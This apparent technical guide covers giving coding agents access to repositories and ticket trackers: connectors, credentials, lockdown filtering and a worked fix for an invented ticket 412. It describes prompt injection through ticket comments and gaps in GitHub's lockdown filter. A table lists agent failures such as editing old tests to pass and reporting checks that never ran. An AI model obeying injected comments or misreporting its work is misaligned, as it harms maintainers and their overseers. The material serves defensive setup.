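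More tools did not solve this problem. ServiceNow's connector had 83, and its agents completed at most 18.5% of the tasks. ERPNext's had only seven, but they could read and change any type of record, and its agents came closest to matching the other two types. Bechard and colleagues then tried a single general tool for calling the API, which closed most of the gap. The other types' advantage therefore came mainly from flexible access to the API, which a connector can also provide. But such a tool is about as hard to restrict as `gh api`.

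The study used unmodified open-source connectors, and its tasks were simple, usually requiring a few API requests on one platform. The automatic checks confirmed that the agent had made the requested change but did not check for other changes. A separate audit found few unintended changes.

Hou and colleagues generated a shell command from every connector tool, so that the command line and the connector offered the same operations, and tested both on 50 long office-style tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, the command line raised success from 8.5% to 17.7% on tasks that required searching through large amounts of data. On lighter tasks the connector did better, with 11.8% success against 7.3%. For the newer Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the choice made little difference to success.

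The choice still affected cost and speed. Command-line runs took 20% to 40% longer and needed at least twice as many turns, partly because the agents had to look up the commands. With Opus 4.8, command-line runs cost $3.52 each and connector runs cost $2.84. With GPT-5.5, the command line was cheaper, at $2.11 per run against $3.51 for the connector. Hou and colleagues attribute this reversal to the host, the software running the model. Claude Code saves large connector results to files, while the OpenAI toolkit used for GPT-5.5 sends them again with each call. A team therefore can't tell which option is cheaper from the number of turns, and has to compare the cost per solved task in its own host.

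### Letting the agent write code that calls tools

Suppose the maintainer wants to know which of 200 open tickets mention a missing last row. With ordinary tool calls, the text of all 200 enters the context. Some hosts instead let the model write a short program that calls the connector's tools:

```python
for number in open_tickets:
    ticket = get_ticket(number)
    if "last row" in ticket["body"]:
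        print(number)
```

The program runs in a sandbox, and the host passes each `get_ticket` call to the connector. The model receives only the printed numbers. In Anthropic's tests on complex research tasks, this approach reduced average token use by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. The weakness is that the model never reads the tickets, and the program above would miss one containing "final record". The extra step is rarely worth it for a single lookup.

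In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) tested a more radical version, in which running code is the agent's only tool. They compared three set-ups: the agent's normal tools, a shell with read-only browsing tools, and a single MCP tool that runs Python and shell code. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each attempted 93 computation tasks and 100 repository fixes from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues. Each agent tried every task three times in each set-up.

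The table compares the code-only set-up with the cheaper of the other two. Costs include an adjustment for caching.

| Tasks | Agent | Change in cost | Change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | −24.6% | 0.0 points |
| Computation | Codex | −6.7% (not significant) | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| Repository fixes | Claude Code | +14.4% (not significant) | −1.7 points (not significant) |
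| Repository fixes | Codex | −19.9% | +0.3 points (not significant) |

The choice of tools affected the agents' costs much more than their ability to solve tasks. On repository fixes, Codex made about 18 model calls with either set of tools, but it combined several lookups in one script and printed less output. Claude Code had to write a script for every edit instead of using its compact editing tool, and produced 40% more output tokens. Much of its extra cost came from tasks it failed. On tasks it could solve in all three set-ups, the cost difference shrank to 4.1% and was again not significant.

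Yang and colleagues could disable Claude Code's other tools, but could only ask Codex not to use its editing tool. Codex still used it a few times, which probably had little effect on the result. The experiment covers the agent's internal tools for working on code, so it doesn't show whether code is also the cheapest way to use a ticket tracker's connector.

### Faulty connectors and poor descriptions

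Connectors have bugs of their own. In *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software*, Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026) examined 407 closed issues from 107 connectors and found verified fixes for 221 of them. Many of the fixes concerned startup, running tools, tool schemas or documentation. For example, a tool's schema may list arguments that its code does not accept, or a configuration may lack a required value. In a local connector, a debugging line printed to standard output can corrupt the messages sent to the host. The sample covers faults that maintainers repaired, so it does not measure how often connectors fail in use.

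The fixes changed a median of two files and 59 lines. Taraghi and colleagues also built a set of 60 real repair tasks. An agent with MCP-specific tools and test feedback solved 34 on the first attempt and 41 within three attempts, while a baseline agent with the same model solved 18 and 26. The remaining failures often involved configuration, packaging or changes across several files.

A model can misuse a connector even when the connector works correctly. According to Anthropic, the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and supplying incorrect arguments, especially when tools have similar names. A schema can require a due date to be text without showing whether to write "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024". Adding sample calls to the tool definitions raised accuracy on complex arguments from 72% to 90% in Anthropic's internal tests.

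Morrow warns against improving tool descriptions one at a time, because a very persuasive one can lead the model to choose that tool when it should use another. GitHub's team therefore tests the tools together, checking both when the model should choose each one and when it should not. Built-in tools can have inaccurate descriptions too. According to its description, OpenCode's editing tool returns an error if the agent hasn't read the file first, but Barbaste and colleagues found no code that enforces this.

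### When each route fits

The host's built-in tools are usually the simplest choice for files in the working directory. They need no additional sign-in, and a dedicated editing tool makes each change easier to review than a script that rewrites the file. Built-in ticket access is just as convenient when the host supports the team's tracker and provides the operations the task needs.

The command line suits a developer who already uses a well-documented program such as `gh`, particularly for searching or filtering many records. The agent needs a shell, and it gets all the access that comes with the developer's login unless the developer gives the program a narrower credential.

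A connector is the better option when several people need to act under their own accounts, when the host has no shell, or when a company wants to permit and record individual operations. Before adopting one, a team should check that the connector's tools cover the work and measure how much context they take up.

An agent that can reach the same system through a connector or the command line may not use each where it works best. In the tests by Hou and colleagues, models with both almost always chose the connector. Some of the models worked more reliably with a fixed division, using the command line for broad searches and the connector for targeted reads and changes. A maintainer who fixes ticket 412 alone can read it with one `gh` command and has little reason to add a connector. If the project later moves to Jira and several maintainers let agents update tickets, a hosted connector with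 a separate sign-in for each person makes more sense.

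## Granting access to code and tickets

The fix for ticket 412 concerns one repository, but the maintainer's own login may open dozens. Whoever connects the agent has to decide, in this order:

1. whose identity the agent uses (the developer's, a bot account's or an app's)
2. which repositories and tracker projects it can reach
3. which tools the model sees
4. which of those tools can change anything
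5. how long the access credential lasts

The credential determines which identity the agent acts under, what it can access and how long that access lasts. The connector's settings determine which tools the agent is offered, but hiding a tool doesn't change the credential's permissions. If the credential allows merging and the agent finds it in its shell, the agent can still merge a pull request with a `gh` command, even when the connector has no merge tool.

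### The developer's identity or a separate one

The quickest option is for the developer to sign in and let the agent act as them. A team can instead create a bot account, which is an ordinary user account for automation, and add it only to the repositories it needs. It can also use an app, a program registered with GitHub that an owner installs on chosen repositories with chosen permissions. The app acts under its own name, such as `github-actions[bot]`.

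A developer's full rights usually go far beyond what an agent needs for one ticket. For example, GitHub's older personal access key, the classic PAT, has a `repo` scope that opens all data in every private repository the user can access, and the key may never expire (GitHub, 2022). If the maintainer of the CSV library also works on an employer's private code, an agent with this key can read both. In GitLost, agents that ran automatically had more access than they needed.

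GitHub introduced fine-grained personal access tokens (PATs) in 2022 to narrow the access a token grants. The token's creator selects the repositories it covers and sets each permission to no access, read, or read and write. A fine-grained PAT can therefore let an agent read tickets but not code.

| Credential | Reach | Lifetime | Tools that GitHub's connector lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic PAT | Everything the user can access, within broad scopes | Can be unlimited | Those that the scopes allow |
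| Fine-grained PAT | Selected repositories and permissions | Until its expiry date | All; GitHub rejects calls that the PAT does not permit |
| OAuth sign-in to the hosted connector | What the user can access, within the approved scopes | Short, with automatic renewal | All; the user approves further scopes when a tool needs them |

Short-lived credentials are less useful to a thief, which is partly why GitHub (2025) recommends OAuth over PATs. They offer less protection against a misled agent, because the host keeps renewing them. Someone still has to revoke access when the work is over.

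### Choosing tools in GitHub's connector

By default, GitHub's connector offers the five groups of tools that Morrow's team settled on. These groups include tools that make changes, such as `push_files`, `delete_file`, `create_repository` and `merge_pull_request` (GitHub, 2026). A maintainer who installs the connector just to look at tickets therefore also gives the model the tools to merge code.

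The user can name individual tools instead. This command starts the local connector with two:

```
github-mcp-server stdio --read-only --tools=issue_read,get_file_contents
```

GitHub found that loading three to ten of the most-used tools uses about 60% to 90% less context than loading the default groups. The connector adds individually named tools to any groups the user has enabled, so naming one tool from an enabled group does not remove the others. A misspelled tool name stops the connector from starting.

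Users can also enable a group and exclude particular tools from it. An exclusion overrides every other setting, but users can easily miss a tool. In one example, GitHub's *Server Configuration Guide* enables the pull request group without `create_pull_request` and `merge_pull_request`, and describes the remaining tools as read and review only. But the group in GitHub's June 2026 list also includes `update_pull_request`, which can close a pull request or change its target branch. An exclusion list also allows any tool that GitHub later adds to the group, so a list of permitted tools is safer.

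Read-only mode removes every tool that can write, even one that the user has requested by name. On the hosted connector, this and the other settings are HTTP headers in the host's configuration. Anyone who can edit that configuration, which may include the agent, can remove the headers.

None of these settings limits the agent to one repository. Most of the tools for code and tickets take the repository's owner and name as arguments, so `get_file_contents` can read any repository the credential grants access to.

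When the connector starts with a classic PAT, it automatically looks up the PAT's scopes and hides the tools they do not cover. This scope filtering cannot separate reading from writing, because `issue_read` requires the same `repo` scope as `merge_pull_request`. If the lookup fails, the connector logs a warning and shows all the tools. With a fine-grained PAT, it always shows all the tools, so a team cannot tell from the list what the agent can do.

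### What lockdown mode withholds

Lockdown mode is an optional setting that keeps text in public repositories away from the model if it was written by someone without push access. If the agent tries to read a ticket or pull request by such a person, the connector returns an error. When the agent reads comments, sub-issues, reviews or review comments, the connector leaves out theirs.

According to GitHub's *lockdown* (2026), content passes the check if any of these is true:

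- The repository is private.
- The author currently has push access.
- The author is a bot that the connector trusts, such as Copilot.
- The author is the user whose credential the connector is using.

The check depends only on who wrote the text. It lets through a hostile instruction that a collaborator has pasted from an email, and it has no effect in a private repository whose tickets quote customers. GitHub's list of affected calls also leaves out searches and a pull request's diff, changed files and commits. `get_file_contents` can read the code in a stranger's unmerged pull request, and the connector's February 2026 source code on GitHub has no check on labels. The documentation for GitHub's Agentic Workflows describes a wider filter that includes discussions. A team that relies on lockdown should test lockdown with each tool the team enables.

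A separate filter, on by default, removes invisible characters, unsafe HTML and some hidden text in code blocks, but not visible instructions.

The user who filed ticket 412 has no push access, so lockdown would stop the agent from reading the ticket. A maintainer could restate the bug in a new ticket, which the agent could read. For agents that sort tickets from everyone, GitHub suggests turning lockdown off and relying on other controls.

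Lockdown can also block too much. The GitHub user dsyme reported in *Lockdown mode doesn't work from GitHub Actions GITHUB_TOKEN or other S2S tokens* that it withheld all public content when the connector used a typical CI or app credential. These credentials could not list a repository's collaborators, so lockdown treated every author as a non-collaborator. The GitHub developer kerobbi (2026) proposed in *Fix lockdown mode permission check* to look up each author's permission separately, and expected this to work with any credential on public repositories. But Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) describes a test in August in which that lookup failed. The tester, who was not a collaborator on the repository, could not read even a ticket by someone who was probably a maintainer.

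A flaw in shared connectors was more serious because it could let strangers' text through. NVD's *CVE-2026-48529 Detail* records that from version 0.22.0 until 1.1.2, a connector serving several users over HTTP ran everyone's lockdown checks with the first user's credential. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529* adds that when that credential expired, the checks failed for all users until someone restarted the connector. Companies that run their own shared copy need version 1.1.2 or later.

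Agentic Workflows also has a finer filter, which applies to both the connector and `gh`. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes five trust levels, from merged code down to blocked users. The workflow's owner sets the minimum level and lists the repositories the agent may read. A maintainer could then add an approval label to ticket 412, which a stranger wrote, so that the agent can read it. The filter does not yet prevent an agent from leaking one repository's data into another, and it treats anything an attacker writes from a maintainer's stolen account as trusted.

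### How Atlassian's connector compares

Atlassian's hosted connector covers Jira, Confluence, the code host Bitbucket and other products. Atlassian promises that the connector never gives an agent more access than the user already has. That can still be a lot of access, because if a developer can edit every Jira project, the agent can too.

Atlassian's *Authentication and authorization* recommends OAuth for people, and API keys only for programs that run without a person, such as CI jobs. Key-based sign-in is off until an administrator enables it. In June 2026, the connector's Bitbucket tools worked only with a key, so a team that wanted them had to enable key-based sign-in. Atlassian's *Configuring authentication via API token* describes keys that belong to a person or to a service account, Atlassian's form of bot account. Jira has separate scopes for reading, writing, searching, deleting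 and managing. An agent that only summarizes tickets doesn't need the scopes for writing, deleting or managing.

Atlassian also gives administrators controls that individual users cannot remove:

- Allowed domains determine which AI tools can connect through OAuth. They do not apply to API keys.
- Network allowlists determine which IP addresses requests can come from, with either type of sign-in.
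- A policy on external sites can stop employees' agents from reading other organizations' Atlassian sites. It requires a paid security plan.
- A permissions page allows or blocks kinds of action for each product, according to Atlassian's *Govern external AI access with the Rovo MCP server*.

GitHub has a central policy for MCP access in Copilot, but the settings for tools, read-only mode and lockdown are part of each connection's configuration. A company that wants the same limits for everyone has to manage those configurations or run a shared connector.

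The organization's audit log records the tool, action and user for every call through Atlassian's connector. Atlassian warns that when a call uses a service account's key, the log shows that account instead of the person who asked for the work. If five developers share the key, an investigator cannot tell from this log which of them started a run.

### The rights ticket 412 needs

Suppose the maintainer gives the agent a fine-grained PAT for only the CSV library. The table lists the permissions the agent needs to turn the ticket into a pull request, then those it should not have. GitHub automatically adds read access to basic repository data.

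| Action | GitHub permission | Connector tool | Grant it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the ticket and its comments | Issues: read | `issue_read` | Yes |
| Read the code | Contents: read | `get_file_contents` | Yes |
| Push a branch | Contents: read and write | `create_branch`, `push_files` | Yes |
| Open a pull request | Pull requests: read and write | `create_pull_request` | Yes |
| Comment on the ticket | Issues: read and write | `add_issue_comment` | Yes |
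| Merge the pull request | Contents: read and write | `merge_pull_request` | Leave out the tool and protect the main branch |
| Edit or close tickets | Issues: read and write | `issue_write` | Leave out the tool |
| Change CI files | Workflows | `push_files` | No |
| Change settings or delete the repository | Administration | None by default | No |
| Manage the secrets of Copilot's agents | Agent secrets | None by default | No |
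| Open the maintainer's other private repositories | Repository selection | Any | No |

A user's test, posted on GitHub, confirmed that write access to Contents and Pull requests is enough to open a pull request. Acrolinx, whose program checks text in repositories, requires write access to Issues to post comments. The names of the permissions to withhold come from the reference list *Fine-grained repository permissions*.

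GitHub's permissions are broader than the steps in the table. A token that can push a branch can also push to the main branch, and one that can comment on tickets can also close them. The maintainer therefore needs branch protection and a short tool list as well as a narrow personal access token. Branch protection is stronger than the tool list because it also applies when the agent uses the shell.

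### Separate credentials for reading and writing

The agent doesn't need write access to the repository to read the ticket and prepare a fix. The maintainer can therefore give it a read-only personal access token (PAT) and let it change a local copy of the code. The maintainer, or a script with its own write credential, can then push the branch and open the pull request.

Suppose a stranger's comment on ticket 412 misleads the agent, which has no other credentials and no open internet access. The result depends on the set-up:

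| The comment tells the agent to | Maintainer's classic PAT | Read-write PAT for the library | Read-only PAT, with a separate credential for pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a file from a private repository into a public ticket | Succeeds | Fails, because the agent cannot read the file | Fails, because the agent can neither read the file nor post |
| Post spam on other tickets | Succeeds in many repositories | Succeeds in the library | Fails |
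| Push to an unprotected main branch | Succeeds in many repositories | Succeeds in the library | Fails |
| Add a harmful line to the fix | Succeeds unless a reviewer notices | Succeeds unless a reviewer notices | Succeeds unless a reviewer notices |

Separating read and write credentials helps only if the agent never holds both in the same run. If the host loads a read-only connector alongside one that can write, the model can read instructions in a comment and use the write connector to carry them out. A forgotten `gh` login in the shell can also give the agent write access during a run meant to be read-only.

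### Signs of a bad set-up

Read access to a whole organization is risky even though the agent cannot use it to change anything. A misled agent can pass on whatever it reads if it also has a way to publish it, such as a comment on a public ticket or a web request. A maintainer can check for overly broad access by asking the agent to open an unrelated private repository; the attempt should fail.

Long-lived keys in configuration files are another warning sign. GitHub advises users to keep personal access tokens (PATs) in environment variables or in a `.env` file outside version control, restrict who can read the configuration, use a different PAT for each project and replace them regularly. Keeping `.env` out of version control prevents an accidental commit, but an agent working in that folder can still read the file. Some hosts, such as the editor Windsurf, require the key in the configuration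 file. VS Code can ask the user for it instead, and an OAuth sign-in needs no such key.

When an agent uses the maintainer's PAT, its comments and pull requests also appear under the maintainer's name, and a reviewer may trust them for that reason. After an incident, nobody can easily separate the agent's actions from the maintainer's. Giving each agent its own app or bot account solves this, provided the team also records who started each run. For ticket 412, the pull request could come from the bot account and name the responsible maintainer in its description.

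## Taking a ticket to a pull request

With access settled, the maintainer can give ticket 412 to an agent. Teams also give agents other kinds of work, and each kind involves different material:

| Task | What the agent reads | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Triage (sorting new tickets) and finding duplicates | The new ticket, older tickets, the project's labels | Labels, an assignee, a link to the duplicate |
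| Bug fix | The ticket, the code, the tests and their output | Code and a test, in a pull request |
| Small feature | The ticket, similar features, the documentation | Code, tests and documentation, in a pull request |
| Tests | The code, existing tests, a report of untested lines | Test files, in a pull request |
| Dependency update | The list of packages, their release notes, CI results | Version numbers and any code that the new version breaks, in a pull request |
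| Documentation | The code, recent changes, existing pages | Text, in a pull request |
| Code review | A pull request, the surrounding code, the linked ticket | Review comments |
| Ticket update | The state of the pull request and its CI jobs | A comment or a new status |

Triage, code review and ticket updates don't change the code, so an agent that does only these tasks doesn't need write access to the code. Updating a dependency often requires downloading packages. Codex runs with network access off by default, according to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation, so a developer may have to allow the download first.

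### Assigning a ticket to Copilot or Codex

Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* describes what happens after a developer assigns a GitHub issue to Copilot. The agent adds an eyes emoji to the issue, creates a branch whose name starts with `copilot/` and opens a draft pull request before it has changed any code. OpenAI's *Use Codex in Linear* describes a different order for Codex, in which a person creates the pull request at the end:

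| | Copilot, from a GitHub issue | Codex, from a Linear ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Assign the issue to Copilot | Assign the ticket to Codex or mention it in a comment |
| Where the agent runs | A temporary environment on GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service | A cloud environment that the team has set up for the repository |
| Choice of repository | The developer's choice at the start | Codex's choice, based on Linear's recommendation |
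| Progress | Commits and status notes on the draft pull request | Updates on the ticket and a more detailed task page |
| Result | A pull request ready for review | A comment with a summary and a link for creating the pull request |

If a Linear ticket does not make clear which repository it concerns, Codex uses the user's most recently used environment. This may be the wrong one, so it is safer to name the repository in the comment that starts the run. Teams can also set a rule that sends every new ticket to Codex, which Linear's *OpenAI Codex agent* (2025) describes as a first pass at the triage queue. These runs use the account of whoever created the ticket.

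Copilot also works from Linear, where users have been able to choose the model and branches, and redirect a run by mentioning Copilot in a comment, since the general release in July 2026 (GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent for Linear is now generally available*, 2026). But when a run starts from Linear, Jira or Azure Boards, Copilot goes straight to a pull request. The option to research the code and agree on a plan first is available only on GitHub's website, so the website is a better starting point for tickets that leave the approach open.

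### Ticket 412, step by step

In this invented run, the maintainer works in a terminal with a local copy of the CSV library, GitHub's connector and a credential limited to that repository. Lockdown mode is off because the person who filed the ticket has no push access.

**Reading the ticket.** The agent calls `issue_read` for the report and again for the comments. The reporter exported a list of people, and the last person was missing. One commenter suspects the file's character encoding. Another found that adding a line break at the end of the file brings the missing row back. The agent relies on the second comment because it is an observation that a test can check.

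**Restating the expected behavior.** Without calling a tool, the model writes down that every row in the source file should appear in the export and that files already ending with a newline should export as before. The ticket does not specify whether the exported file should end with a newline. The existing tests check for one, so the agent does not change that behavior.

**Finding the code.** A text search for "export" in the shell leads to `export.py`, which calls a function in `rows.py`:

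```python
def split_rows(text):
    return text.split("\n")[:-1]
```

The function splits the text at each newline and discards the last piece. If the text ends with a newline, that piece is empty and nothing is lost. Otherwise, the function drops the last row. The agent could work around this in `export.py`, but it searches again and finds that the import code also calls `split_rows`, so it decides to fix the shared function.

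**Reproducing the fault.** With the host's editing tool, the agent adds a test and then runs it in the shell:

```python
def test_last_row_without_final_newline():
    assert split_rows("id,name\n1,Ada") == ["id,name", "1,Ada"]
```

The test fails because the function returns only the header. The agent tested `split_rows` directly, which is quicker than exporting a whole file and points to the cause.

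**Editing.** Deleting `[:-1]` would make the new test pass, but it would add an empty row to every file that does end with a newline. The agent instead removes the last piece only when it is empty:

```python
def split_rows(text):
    rows = text.split("\n")
    if rows[-1] == "":
        rows.pop()
    return rows
```

**Running the tests.** The agent runs the new test in the shell and then chooses to run the full suite, because other code depends on the function. Both runs pass.

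The agent creates a branch with `create_branch`, pushes only the two files it changed with `push_files`, and opens the pull request with `create_pull_request`. The description gives the cause, the change and the tests the agent ran. It also contains "Fixes #412", which makes GitHub close the ticket when someone merges the change.

**Commenting on the ticket.** Finally, the agent calls `add_issue_comment` to post a link to the pull request. The agent describes the fix as proposed because nobody has reviewed it yet.

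Each step can go wrong in a way that the maintainer can recognize:

| Step | Typical failure | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The agent accepts a commenter's guess as fact | Its summary blames the encoding |
| Restate | It widens the task | The plan includes options nobody requested |
| Find | It stops where the symptom appears | Only `export.py` changes, and imports still lose the row |
| Reproduce | The test's sample text ends with a newline | The new test passes before the fix |
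| Edit | The fix breaks the ordinary case | Older tests fail because of an extra empty row |
| Run tests | The agent changes an old test to make it pass | The diff alters tests unrelated to the ticket |
| Open pull request | The description lists checks that never ran | The session log has no matching command |
| Comment | The agent announces the bug as fixed | The pull request is still open |

### How agents find relevant code

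One text search was enough for ticket 412 because the ticket and the code both use the word "export". Pu, Li and Chen (2026), in *TypeScript Repository Indexing for Code Agent Retrieval*, note that text search works on any codebase without preparation. However, it misses code that uses different words and returns unrelated code that uses the same ones. Some systems instead search by similarity, comparing numerical representations of the question and the code. This helps with questions in plain language but does not show which function calls which.

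A language server, the program behind an editor's "go to definition" command, can follow those connections because it works out what each name in the code refers to. In an example by Pu and colleagues, one TypeScript file defines a class named `UserRepo`, a second file passes it on under the name `Repo`, and a third uses `Repo`. A text search for `UserRepo` misses the third file, but a language server can trace the name through all three.

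Language servers look up one name at a time, which is fine for a few questions but slow for mapping a whole project. An index does this work in advance and stores functions, types and the connections between them for the agent to query, often through an MCP connector. Pu and colleagues built an indexer that takes this information directly from the TypeScript compiler. It processed the 1.23 million lines of Sentry, an error-monitoring platform, in just under 12 minutes.

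An index can fall behind the code. In *CodeNib*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) updated stored code graphs after 24 changes and compared them with graphs built from scratch. Every update finished without an error, but only 13 produced the right graph. Their stored lookups were ready in 1.2 seconds, compared with 6.4 for a live language server, but gave the same locations as the server for only 705 of 940 requests. An agent should therefore open the current file before it edits anything an index has pointed to.

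Search results also keep taking up context after the agent has used them. Yu and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a list of code likely to be relevant to each of 200 repair tasks, then removed the list once the model had opened its first source file. The model solved 79 tasks this way, compared with 66 when it searched on its own and 56 with the repository map from the coding agent Aider. It did better mainly because it reached a finished answer more often within the same budget.

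### Whether agents retrieve the code that matters

*ContextBench* (2026) measures the search itself. It contains 1,136 tasks from 66 repositories in eight programming languages. For each task, experienced developers started from the accepted fix, traced the code it depends on and marked the parts needed to solve the task. They checked each selection by giving GPT-5 only that code and testing whether it could write a working fix in several attempts. If GPT-5 could not, other developers traced the code again.

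The benchmark records which code an agent opens and compares it with the marked code. Recall is the share of the marked code that the agent opened, and precision is the share of the opened code that was marked. The table shows results for 500 of the tasks, with each model using the same simple agent, mini-SWE-agent, which searches with shell commands:

| Model | Recall, files | Recall, lines | Precision, lines | Tasks solved |
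|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.2% | 60.6% | 30.1% | 47.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.0% | 58.8% | 37.4% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.7% | 31.3% | 52.9% | 36.4% |
| Devstral 2 | 66.0% | 40.4% | 48.5% | 40.2% |

All four models missed at least 39% of the lines they needed. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the most, but well over half of what they opened was unnecessary. They also solved the most tasks, which fits the idea that finding more of the needed lines helps, though four models are too few to prove it. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may search better.

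Models did not always use the right code after opening it. *ContextBench* also measures how much of the retrieved context a model drops before its final patch, with 0 meaning no loss. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.18 and 0.20, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 scored about 0.43.

More elaborate search tools made little difference. Among five agents running GPT-5, mini-SWE-agent had the best balance of recall and precision in the files it opened. Prometheus, which searches a graph of the code, opened more unnecessary files but solved 51.2% of the tasks, four percentage points more than mini-SWE-agent.

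### Five maps of the same code

Sepidband, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Agents See Code?*, tested which kind of map helps an agent most. They built five MCP connectors, each offering a different view of a repository:

- The syntax tree shows which functions and classes each file contains.
- The call graph shows which functions call each other.
- The dependency graph shows which files import each other.
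- The documentation view searches comments and descriptions.
- The hybrid combines the other four.

Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 attempted 732 tasks from four benchmarks, once with its ordinary tools and once with each map. The ranges cover the five maps:

| Task | Success without a map | Success with a map | Change in tokens | Time without and with a map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the faulty file in the Linux kernel | 71.7% | 75.7–82.9% | −25% to −39% | 67 s; 82–106 s |
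| Repair a program | 49.0% | 44.3–50.6% | −17% to −26% | 269 s; 194–209 s |
| Fix a security flaw | 28.9% | 25.3–34.3% | −10% to +2% | 66 s; 136–290 s |
| Write a test that reproduces a bug | 44.7% | 37.9–47.8% | +1% to +12% | 161 s; 170–201 s |

An agent succeeded at a Linux task if the right file was among its ten suggestions. Maps helped most on these tasks because finding the file was the whole task. The hybrid did best. On program repair, maps mainly saved tokens, because agents used them instead of reading files. When an agent with a map failed a repair that the ordinary agent had solved, it had usually found the right file but written the wrong fix.

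Two Linux bugs show why no single way of finding faulty code works for every ticket. In the first, the kernel froze while copying files to a network drive, but the fault was two layers further down, in the code for remote calls. The call graph helped the agent find it, while the ordinary agent took 42 actions and still missed it. In the second, a Wi-Fi card hung when the computer went to sleep. No direct call connected the symptom to the faulty driver, so the call graph misled the agent, while an ordinary keyword search ranked the right file first.

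Maps can also waste tokens. When one report named the faulty file, the agent with the documentation view kept exploring and used 27.7 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent.

Sepidband and colleagues ran each task only once per setup, with a small model at its lowest effort setting, so differences of a few percentage points may be chance. They also told the agents to query the map first, and forced them to on repair tasks, so some of the token savings may come from that instruction. Text search is enough for a small project like the CSV library, but a map is more worthwhile in a large codebase where tickets describe symptoms far from their causes.

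### What makes a ticket suitable for an agent

A well-written ticket can spare the agent much of this searching. OpenAI warns that Codex may not be able to tell where to work in a large codebase if the ticket is vague. In *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?*, Sayagh (2025) studied 3,180 Copilot pull requests and the issues behind them to find the features of successful tickets. GPT-5-mini scored each issue from 0 to 5 on 32 criteria, such as clarity, scope and guidance on testing. Sayagh checked a sample by hand and found the scoring mostly reliable.

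Issues that led to merged pull requests tended to be short, self-contained and limited to one well-defined change. They named the relevant files, suggested an approach and divided the work into manageable steps. Issues that involved outside services, dependencies or special configuration led to merged changes less often.

Sayagh trained a model on these scores and other features of the issues, and it could predict moderately well whether a pull request would be merged. Given one issue whose pull request was merged and one whose was not, the model would rank the merged one higher about 72% of the time. But Sayagh did not rewrite any tickets to see whether the results improved. Short tickets may succeed because they describe easy tasks, and work that depends on outside services is probably harder however well it is described.

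The advice still costs little to follow. The maintainer could restate ticket 412 like this:

> Exporting a file without a final newline leaves out the last row. For example, `id,name\n1,Ada` exports only the header. Both lines should appear. Files that end with a newline should export as they do now. The code that splits rows is in `rows.py`. Please add a test.

This version gives the agent an input, the expected result, a limit on the change and a place to start. It leaves out the encoding theory.

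### What instruction files add

Some guidance applies to every ticket, and teams usually put it in an instruction file such as AGENTS.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help agents solve more tasks. The study ran four combinations of agent and model on 138 tasks from 12 repositories whose developers had written such files. The developers' files raised success by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance, and raised costs by up to 19%. Agent-generated files slightly lowered success, which could also be chance, and raised costs by 20% or more.

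The agents did follow the instructions in the files. They used uv, a package manager, an average of 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and opened more files, which explains much of the extra cost. Repository overviews did not help them reach the relevant files sooner.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no clear effect of instruction files on success in 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex. The runs covered only 17 tasks, so the study could have missed even a large effect. Khatri examined the near misses and concluded that the agents had made mistakes in design and implementation that no fact in the instruction file would have prevented.

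The evidence on speed is more favorable. Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, had Codex recreate 124 pull requests with and without the file. The median run with the file took 70 seconds instead of 99 and produced 17% fewer output tokens. They did not test whether the code was correct. The pull requests changed at most 100 lines, and the studies used different repositories, so it is unclear why Gloaguen and colleagues found higher costs.

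One project in Khatri's study suggests that warning an agent about slow tests saves time. The project's file said that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With this warning, Claude Code ran the full suite less often, and its average time fell from 45 to 34 minutes, though this result covers only five tasks.

An outdated instruction file can do harm. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the file asked for one convention and the code used another, such as `print` instead of logging. Claude Code and Codex followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually obeyed the file. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

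Xu and Wu attribute this to how the text reaches the model. The host presents the file as instructions, while code arrives as tool output, which developers train models to give less authority as a protection against prompt injection. Xu and Wu also tested adding a sentence to the user's own instruction file that told the agent to follow the existing code in a conflict and report the mismatch. With that sentence, 91.4% of choices matched the code, and no agent rewrote existing code.

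In every test project, the code was right and the file was wrong. If a team has written down a new convention but not yet updated the code, the same sentence would make the agent keep following the old convention, so the team would have to state that exception.

For the CSV library, a useful file would contain the test command, any slow tests to avoid, and rules that the code doesn't show, such as supporting an old version of Python. A description of the folders would mostly add to the cost of running the agent.

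### When the agent should ask

Good tickets and instruction files still leave some questions unanswered. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice such gaps. It introduced three to five gaps into each of 300 programming and database tasks. A gap could be a missing value, an ambiguous request or two contradictory requirements. The agents had a tool for asking a simulated colleague, who answered only if the question concerned one of the gaps.

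Four models solved 67% to 85% of the programming tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had all the information, but only 1% to 9% when they had to ask for it. They asked about 24% to 36% of the gaps in the information, and 44% to 74% of their questions were irrelevant. The test is strict because an agent has to close every gap to pass. An agent with an independent 35% chance of asking about each of four gaps would ask about all four in only 1.5% of attempts (0.35⁴).

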